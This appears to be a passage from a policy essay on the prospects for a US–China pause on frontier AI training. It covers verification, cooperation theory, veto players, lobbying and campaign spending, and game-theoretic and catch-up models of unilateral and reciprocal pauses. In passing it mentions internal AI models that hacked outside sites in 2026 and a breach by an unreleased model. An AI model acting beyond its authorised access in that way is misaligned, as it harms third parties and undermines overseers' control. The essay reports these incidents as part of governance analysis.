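A general pause would avoid part of this problem. If two countries stop all training above a certain size, inspectors do not have to know what each model is for. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option from the interwar period, when governments worried that a rival could quickly convert civilian vehicles and factories to military use. A ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check, but the great powers would have had to give up trucks and tractors. A pause on AI has the same drawback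 on a smaller scale, because countries would give up the civilian benefits of more capable models, although people could keep using existing ones.

Software is also much easier to copy and hide than most weapons. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels. A trained model is a set of files that a government can copy and keep anywhere. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile but cannot confirm that a state has deleted its last copy of a model.

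A treaty might therefore do better to limit the large data centres in which companies train models. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice by American and Soviet negotiators, who limited missile launchers because satellites could reliably observe the launchers but not the missiles themselves. However, limits on new training do nothing about dangerous models that both countries already have.

Military data centres would probably be the hardest to inspect. If a data centre also serves an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory, an inspector who checks what its chips are doing might learn about codebreaking or military plans. Exempting such sites would protect those secrets but leave each government an obvious place to cheat. Commercial data centres have secrets too, such as training methods that an inspector could pass on to help the other country catch up.

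Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-run facilities than for one where the government controls information and the military runs the sites. This suggests inspections would worry China more than the United States. But the country with the better models has more to lose if its technical methods leak.

In principle, international inspectors who reported only whether each state was complying would remove the problem. But both states would have to trust that the inspectors were impartial and not infiltrated by the other side, and the American use of inspections in Iraq gives them reason to doubt this. A company may also worry that a regulator will leak its secrets to a competitor, but it does not normally expect its own government to use them to destroy it, and it can go to court if officials misuse them.

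Inspections would also show who is ahead. If a country is further behind than its rival believes, it would lose bargaining power when inspectors found out. Even without inspections, a country that knows it is behind has reason to oppose a freeze. When the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile and bomber forces in 1964, the Soviet Union rejected the inspections, but Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI could cite secrecy as its reason for opposing a pause when it mainly objects to the terms.

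### Why states cooperate anyway

States do cooperate even without a government above them. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argue that cooperation is more likely when states share interests, expect to keep dealing with each other, and are few in number. Each can then answer cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. In Fearon's example, each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone on the understanding that if it shot them down, it would lose its own. Axelrod and Keohane add that cooperation also depends on institutions, links between issues, and leaders' perceptions, which they consider often decisive.

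The competition between the United States and China meets some of these conditions fairly well. Only two countries are involved, and they will have to keep dealing with each other. Whether they share an interest in slowing down depends largely on whether both governments believe they could lose control of AI. Jervis (1999) argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists and their neoliberal critics disagree more about whether conflict is unnecessary than about how much of it there is. A race between two governments that both fear losing control of AI is unnecessary in this sense. Better monitoring could help end such a race, but not one in which either government sees no danger and wants to win.

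Retaliation may also work less well than it did for satellites, because it deters cheating only if the cheated state can still respond. Fearon makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that takes power may cripple its opponents with a single breach of the agreement. A secret AI project could have the same effect if it gave one country a decisive advantage before the other noticed. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, the other country could credibly threaten to resume development and catch up. How well Axelrod and Keohane's argument applies to AI therefore depends heavily on how fast a secret lead turns into power.

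A second reply to the pessimists is that states mostly keep their treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that theorists exaggerate the fear of deliberate cheating. As Fearon reports, they thought governments would not work so hard on drafting and negotiating treaties unless they expected the treaties to constrain both sides. Other scholars likewise found that negotiators in economic diplomacy seemed to worry much more about who would make concessions than about who would cheat.

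George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little of them. States choose how demanding an agreement will be, and they agree only to what they expect to be able to enforce. A government that promises roughly what it already planned to do will have an excellent record of compliance. In their view, American and Soviet arms agreements did not greatly change what either side built.

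Fearon accepts much of this. In his model, states do not bargain seriously over agreements they could not enforce, so a record of negotiations and treaties leaves out the cases where fear of cheating mattered most. But he adds that if this fear had kept states from agreements they badly wanted, their leaders should have been frustrated and looking for better ways to monitor each other. He does not think this describes Washington in the 1950s, when many officials doubted they could verify an arms agreement but also believed the United States would be safer with an arms build-up.

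The same test applies to AI. A government that wanted a strict agreement and feared only cheating would have good reason to pay for research on inspections. One that objected to verification but did nothing to improve it would probably have other reasons for refusing an agreement.

After this exchange, the argument from anarchy is stronger for demanding treaties than for treaties in general. States could probably keep an agreement to report AI accidents to each other, since they would give up little by doing so. A pause would require them to give up something that both sides may see as central to their power, so the good record of compliance with easier treaties is weak evidence that they would keep to it.

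Companies also comply more readily with rules that require little of them, but they cannot opt out of a strict law the way a state can refuse to sign a strict treaty.

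## When is coordination at home the harder task?

A government's powers to inspect and punish help only once it has decided to use them. In a democracy, that decision can require the consent of several institutions, whereas two heads of government can agree on something in an afternoon. The companies that a strict law would bind, including some of the world's richest, can also try to stop the legislature from passing it.

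Milner (1991), in *The assumption of anarchy in international relations theory*, argues that scholars exaggerate the contrast between order at home and anarchy abroad. They use "anarchy" to mean either disorder or the lack of a government. The first sense fits badly because international politics has persistent elements of order. Whether the second fits depends on what counts as governing, and Milner finds different degrees of hierarchy in both domestic and international politics. For example, a government fighting a civil war has little authority over part of its own territory, while members of the European Union accept the rulings of a common court. Waltz admitted that anarchy and hierarchy were ideal types, but he declined to treat them as two ends of a scale because he wanted a simple theory.

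Milner also objects that the sharp division makes all states look the same and separates international politics from all other politics. She would combine anarchy with interdependence, meaning that what each party can achieve depends on what the others choose. As long as no law limits how fast they develop AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are interdependent in much the same way as the United States and China.

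Domestic and international coordination still differ, however. In *Beyond anarchy*, Nexon argues that a ranking among states challenges the usual picture of states under anarchy only when one body actually governs others. Congress has that kind of authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, so coordination at home depends on whether Congress will use it.

### Who gets organised

The economist Mancur Olson gave one reason why coordination might not be easier within a country. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake, even if the large group would gain more in total. Everyone in the large group benefits whether or not they help, and one person's contribution changes almost nothing, so most people leave the work to others.

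Suppose a safety law would cost five companies 10 billion dollars each and be worth 400 dollars to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain 100 billion dollars and the companies would lose 50 billion. Suppose also that every 50 million dollars of campaigning shifts the law's chances by one percentage point. A company that spends 50 million against the law can expect to save 100 million. An adult who gives 100 dollars to support it can expect to gain less than a thousandth of a cent.

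AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) calculates a total of only $5.79 million from the companies' own figures and attributes the gap to differences in accounting. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

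These sums are tiny compared with what a strict law could cost the companies, and the companies don't spend all of the money opposing regulation. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, as well as antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Election spending is a better test of Olson's theory, because the two main groups wanted opposite things. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, started in August 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that about $75 million of this came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's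 *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results in the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

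In CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, the totals are lower but the safety side is also ahead, $39 million to $34 million. The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary 39% to 35%. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against him that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to that election's contested races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

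Olson's theory does not predict that the side asking for stricter rules would spend more, but the general public was not paying for its campaign. Both networks relied largely on money from the technology industry. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Supporters of regulation could compete because part of the industry agreed with them, and they would lose much of their funding if that part stopped supporting regulation.

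A large group can also win without much money, because voting takes little effort. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not. Olson's argument probably applies better after an election, when lobbyists and congressional staff work out the details of a bill and few voters are watching. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists company influence among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, but he considers that influence reversible, unlike progress in training methods, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo.

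### Who can block a law

Opponents of a law have an easier task than its supporters, because they only need to stop it at one stage. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone who must agree to a policy change a "veto player". In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that change becomes harder as there are more veto players and as their preferences move further apart. If five bodies each had an independent 80% chance of approving a law, it would pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real institutions' decisions are not independent, though. An institution whose preferences lie between those of two others adds no obstacle, because it will accept any change they both prefer.

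The FRONTIER Act is a fairly mild example. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and deals with matters such as audits and incident reports, so it requires far less than a pause would.

The two sponsors met resistance before they had a bill. Their June draft would have required audits of the leading companies twice a year, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Then 203 state lawmakers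 signed a letter against the freeze.

A bill normally has to get through committee, and the committee's chair can let it die by never scheduling it. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends in January have to start again. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI in order to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

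One bill that comes closer to a pause was still in committee in late November. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it might not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind the breach that preceded the bill.

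Both chambers then have to pass the same text. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, but Ted Lieu, who is joining their leadership, says he would reject a bill that kept states from setting stricter rules. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The Democrats will have 56, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were already negotiating a separate safety bill in September but disagreed over how far it should go.

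The president can veto an AI bill that Congress passes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a White House framework that asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from regulating AI development. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

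Companies can still challenge a federal law in court after it is signed, and judges may have to decide which state laws it displaces. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, which would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

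A floor may win over Democrats such as Lieu, but it gives the industry much less reason to support the bill, because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. It also gives the president less of what he asked for. A concession to one veto player can therefore lose the support of another.

The AI industry has run into the same obstacles. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Veto players protect whatever rules already exist, and because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, deadlock there suits companies that want to keep developing AI.

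States can often act faster, especially where one party controls the governorship and both chambers, as Democrats soon will in six more states. But the federal government can pressure them. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a Utah House committee passed a bill on frontier developers without dissent, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor plans to bring it back.

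### Two leaders and a legislature

A summit agreement involves far fewer people than a law passed at home. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither needed a vote at home to do so. In May 2026, Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing produced a plan for talks on AI safety, while Congress still had not agreed on an AI bill.

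These agreements need agencies to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned talks, warns that without such agencies, an endorsement by two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The two governments had already opened a channel on AI in Geneva in 2024, but it did not survive the change of American president. According to the analysis, this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models.

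The United States still has no institution with both enough experience in testing AI models and enough authority over the companies that build them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The security agencies have more authority but less experience. If Trump and Xi agreed to stop large training runs, the American side would still have to decide who checks the companies and what law obliges them to stop. A strict agreement therefore faces the same domestic opponents as a strict law, a problem the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game.

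Comparing a summit statement with a statute is also unfair, because promises can be quick to arrange at home too. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Like a summit statement, the accord did not need a vote in Congress, and Trump called it "morally binding".

Opponents can still influence a president who avoids Congress. Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed it. In June he signed a weaker version, under which the government only asks companies to submit powerful models for review before release. Coordination at home is most clearly harder when the domestic measure needs a law but a president can make the foreign agreement alone, such as one to set up a hotline for AI accidents.

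### Could a few executives do it themselves?

Katja Grace argues in *an easy coordination problem* (April 2026) that talk of arms races and game theory obscures how few people would have to agree. She names four company leaders and counts the leader of China as necessary too. She asks whether he is beyond reason, or whether these executives have nothing he wants. She thinks that if they decided together on a pause, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify it. She offers no plan, but she challenges executives who say they have no choice.

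Readers who replied to *an easy coordination problem* gave several reasons why agreement might be harder than it looks. One argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have "borrowed" power, which they may lose if they stop making progress in AI. Musk has more formal ownership, but he still needs capital from people who expect growth. Another reader noted that chief executives do not fully control their companies. Brockman's cancelled donation supports this, although the employees in his case opposed the campaign for lighter rules.

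Other replies questioned whether the executives want a pause at all. Executives who believe their company's methods will keep AI safe may see the race mainly as a contest for power, or fear a careless rival more than their own speed. An executive might prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance of destroying it, to a guaranteed half share. One reader thought the executives would stop only if they became afraid themselves.

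The objection about borrowed power is a serious problem for a private deal, but it also supports a law, because investors would have less reason to replace an executive for slowing down if every competitor had to slow down too. Grace's list also leaves out Meta, which could keep training while the other companies paused. The last company still training would gain the most from refusing to pause.

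### Does China avoid these problems?

China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, an opposition party that can block laws, or independent courts that can strike them down. By Tsebelis's count, they have far fewer veto players than an American president does. They also have a tool that Washington lacks, a registration system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China that acts as the main clearance process for generative AI services. The agency requires security assessments from developers of large models.

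Asia Society describes China's system as "fragmented by design". Separate bodies handle online content, industrial policy, economic planning, research, policing, intelligence and military uses of AI, and none both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority over the others. Since the 2022 party congress, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. Cai Qi's responsibilities include information control and security, while Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and technology. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI, but it lacks the rank and budget to direct the planners, the security services or the army.

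None of these bodies can formally veto a decision by Xi, but they can influence what he hears about the dangers of AI, and they could delay or weaken an order that hurt their goals. Companies can resist too. The National Data Administration reportedly met resistance when it tried to inventory the data that large technology companies hold, even though an inventory demands much less of a company than a pause would.

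Provinces could also obstruct a pause. Beijing spreads the local policy experiments it likes, partly through provincial party committees. Local officials who have built an AI industry would have reason to protect it from a pause, although there is less evidence of this than of rivalry between national agencies. Xi could probably order a pause faster than an American president could get one through Congress, but he would depend on many of these officials to tell him whether companies were obeying it.

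## How does a rival power affect the chances of a domestic pause?

A leader who could get a pause past every opponent at home would still face the objection that the rival country will carry on. If the United States stopped its companies from training more capable models and China did not, Chinese companies would catch up and might overtake them. The United States would then have less say over how anyone builds the technology, and the danger would remain. This objection applies fully to a pause but hardly at all to a mild rule, such as a duty to report accidents, which barely slows anyone down.

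### Two governments that refuse to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, American officials repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also called the whole concern a hoax and said critics were helping people who wanted AI to fail, possibly including China (Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*). Later that month, he and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

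Trump has suggested both that China would not join a pause and that the danger is a hoax. A verified Chinese commitment might change his mind if he opposes a pause because of China, but not if he thinks the danger is a hoax, because he would then see nothing to gain from both countries stopping.

Some people who want a slowdown also want to stay ahead. Amodei has argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, by contrast, wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His argument addresses companies that are willing and able to stop, but not those that expect competitors to take their place.

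Beijing has refused as well. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown. In December, Chinese AI experts rejected the American companies' calls and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

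The Chinese statements are weaker evidence that China would reject any pause than they seem. Beijing was responding to an American executive who wanted the United States to stay ahead and China to get fewer chips. An official could reject that and still accept a pause on equal terms, which Trump has shown no interest in offering. China's cyberspace regulator has also updated its AI safety framework, which stresses monitoring whether AI could escape human control. Still, each government can quote the refusals against anyone at home who proposes a pause.

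### Carlsmith's race in numbers

Carlsmith describes a race between two countries in which one government estimates the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The winner shapes the world order if humanity survives the race, but if neither country rushes, the result is somewhere between the orders each would have created.

To see what your government should do, we need to put values on these outcomes. Suppose that your own order is worth 1, your rival's is worth 0.4 and extinction is worth 0. A shared order is worth S, and if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. Your expected payoffs are then:

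| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 0.9 × S | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.33 |

If your rival races, you get 0.33 by racing and only 0.16 by slowing down, so on these numbers the objection to pausing alone is correct. If your rival slows down, you get 0.9 × S by slowing down too, which is more than the 0.5 you get by racing when S is above about 0.56. If your rival's payoffs mirror yours, the game is a stag hunt above that value and a prisoner's dilemma below it. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both countries would prefer slowing down together to racing, because S is at least 0.4, so each would get at least 0.36 rather than 0.33.

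A shared order halfway between the two national ones is worth 0.7, which makes the game a stag hunt. Your government does better by slowing down only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will slow down too. If the shared order is worth only 0.6, that threshold rises to 81%. Better monitoring could make a pause more acceptable at home by making the government more confident that the rival will slow down.

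A government's opinion of its rival also matters. If it thinks a world run by its rival would be worth nothing, a halfway order is worth 0.5, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith takes this fear seriously and thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian states gain lasting dominance.

A government's beliefs about AI risk matter even more. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 5% whatever anyone does. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 to it. With S at 0.7, slowing down together and racing together are each worth 0.665. This government would race if its rival paused, and it would gain nothing from a treaty.

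Carlsmith also points out that two racing countries may create two separate risks. If both finish building and the risks are independent, humanity's chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The payoff from racing together then drops to 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7), which is less than the 0.16 from slowing down alone. A government would then do better to pause even if its rival races. But this assumes that the first country to finish does nothing to stop the second from building something dangerous.

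### Pausing alone or together

In a stag hunt, a government that would never pause alone may be willing to pause if its rival does too. A reciprocal pause, which each country keeps only as long as the other does, can therefore be more likely than a unilateral one, even though more governments have to agree to it.

Suppose that the United States and China would each pause alone with a probability of 5%, but would each pause with a probability of 50% if the other did the same. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that negotiators can find a workable deal, with terms and inspections both sides could accept. The probability of a reciprocal pause is then

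0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%

compared with 5% for an American pause adopted whatever China does. If the chance of a workable deal were below 20%, the unilateral pause would be the likelier of the two.

The calculation assumes that the three probabilities are independent, but they probably are not. A serious accident could frighten both governments at once. If they were always willing at the same time, the combined probability would double to 15%. But a country may want a freeze mainly when it is ahead, which is when its rival least wants one. If one government were willing only when the other was not, the combined probability would be zero.

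A reciprocal pause includes a domestic one, because each government has to stop its own companies. If a government that would pause alone would also accept a deal, the total probability of an American pause in this example is about 12%, with 5% from pausing alone and nearly 7% that depends on China, so most of the chance of a domestic pause comes from the possibility of an international one. Legislators may also put in writing that their country should act only if others do, as the US Senate did for climate treaties in its 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution.

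Many advocates of a pause already accept that a rival power would have to pause too. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter proposes a pause with China while an opponent keeps attacking a pause without it. Alexander writes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he quotes three advocates. The activist group PauseAI says it primarily wants a treaty, and that China would have to sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a pause, says the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, wants companies to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

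Three quotations can't show what everyone wants, and some politicians have since been less careful. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Her post, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not make either conditional on China. Krueger also said he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down, a claim that is harder to maintain after Beijing's statements that autumn. But Alexander is right that an argument against one country pausing alone does not refute a proposal for countries to pause together.

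### How long could a leader stop?

How much a country loses by pausing alone depends on how fast its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower, and leaves out competition between labs inside each country. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge and methods from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap.

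A follower that is far behind therefore has a lot to copy, while one that is close behind has little. If the leader stops, the follower advances quickly at first, then slows down and has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. In a simple version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1, so a country six months behind catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and it takes a year.

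Gan uses this relationship in reverse. The AI Futures Project judges that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Using a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, Gan calculates with his full model that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share, and it can't independently support the 12-month estimate because Gan derived it from that estimate. The share also depends heavily on the lag. In the simple version, it falls from 94% with a four-month lag to 58% with an eight-month lag.

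Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI automated more of the research.

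The leader might still win the race after being overtaken. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then restarts with much more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the pace the leader could manage at the same level, though this figure comes from the same assumptions as the 81%. If Chinese companies are that dependent on copying, losing the lead for a while matters much less than the objection suggests. It would matter more if a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting military advantage.

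A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it devotes at least about 0.85% of its compute to capability research. The common rule from his separate model of competing labs allows only 0.06%, which would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. If safety research stays at its usual 5% of compute, the best constant rule that preserves the lead allows 2.5% for capability research. The world then faces a 57% risk, more than half of it from the follower.

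### When a rule at home raises the danger elsewhere

Gan also compares several rules that the leading country might adopt while the follower races. The AI Futures Project has proposed versions of most of them. In the table's second-to-last column, the first country to finish development ends the danger in both countries, for example by intervening to stop the other's project. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development.

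| Rule in the leading country | Keeps its lead? | Risk to the world if the winner ends the danger | Risk to the world if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | Yes, barely | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | No | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | Yes | 41% | 86% |
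| Monthly limit on risk | Yes | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | Yes | 87% | 97% |

If we ignore the follower, the risk from the leader's own development falls from 75% to 65% under the limit on risk and to 68% under the rule on older models. With the follower racing, both rules raise the risk to the world above the 80% of an unrestricted race. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up at a high level of capability, and in the model it learns about safety only half as fast. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk in the unrestricted race and 47 under the limit on risk. The rule that fixes shares of compute does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

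This result challenges the AI Futures Project's preference for a cap on risk over its other instruments. However, Gan tests only one setting of the cap, and his follower does not react to the leader. The result also depends on whether finishing first makes everyone safe. If it does not, the cap makes almost no difference, and the rule on older models slightly lowers the danger. I would conclude only that a government whose rival is racing should be wary of rules that bind just at the end, not that domestic rules backfire in general.

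The two versions of the 12-month pause differ only in how the leader uses the compute it frees. The risk falls from 80% to 29% if the compute goes to safety research, but only to 71% if it goes to customers. This supports the reply that a country can use its lead to work on safety, but it also shows that the lead helps little if the country merely waits. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause resembles the version in which the compute goes to customers.

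If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken, but both countries can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%. This result, too, assumes that the winner ends the danger. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%. Pausing alone also helps less if AI develops more slowly. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49%.

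### Copying, chips and the size of the lead

*America First* argues that if Chinese companies depend on American models, slowing American companies might slow everyone. On a simplified view, American companies develop the most advanced models, and Chinese companies follow by distillation (training a model on another model's answers), then release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The essay suggests that coordination among American companies might then work almost as well as a global agreement, and much faster.

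The evidence for this is thin. *America First* relies mostly on social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of what went into Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It describes its argument as speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign release derives from American models. It also acknowledges that Chinese companies have developed several techniques that American companies now use, and that they trail American companies by only months despite having less compute.

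Even if the claim about copying is right, it supports a short pause better than a long one, because a company that copies can keep advancing until it reaches the model it is copying. The essay also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve their lead. But much of the danger would remain, since the models that hacked outside sites in 2026 were internal.

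The length of pause the lead would allow is uncertain for the same reason. "Only months" and the AI Futures Project's four to eight months are both judgments. Outsiders can compare released models, but the relevant gap is between the best models each country has, including unreleased ones. A Chinese company could also reach the frontier during an American pause and publish its model's weights. People in many other countries could then use the model and build on it, and no government could recall the files.

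The United States can try to lengthen its lead by restricting access to its chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give such companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

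The rule shows how easily companies could get around the earlier controls. Chinese companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The government still licenses some sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

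In Gan's model, chip controls help, but protecting research from copying helps more. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better security against copying, lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the risk falls from 29% to 24% with slower capacity growth and to 18% with slower diffusion. Gan does not model either policy's cost or feasibility.

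Controls that make it safer for the United States to pause alone may make a joint pause with China harder to arrange, because they can strain diplomacy. Trump and Xi pledged more cooperation on AI at their summit in Shenzhen that week, but China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the earlier example, if the dispute cut the chance of a workable deal from 30% to 15%, the chance of a reciprocal pause would fall to 3.75%, below the 5% for a unilateral one.

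## What would a pause between rival states need to hold?

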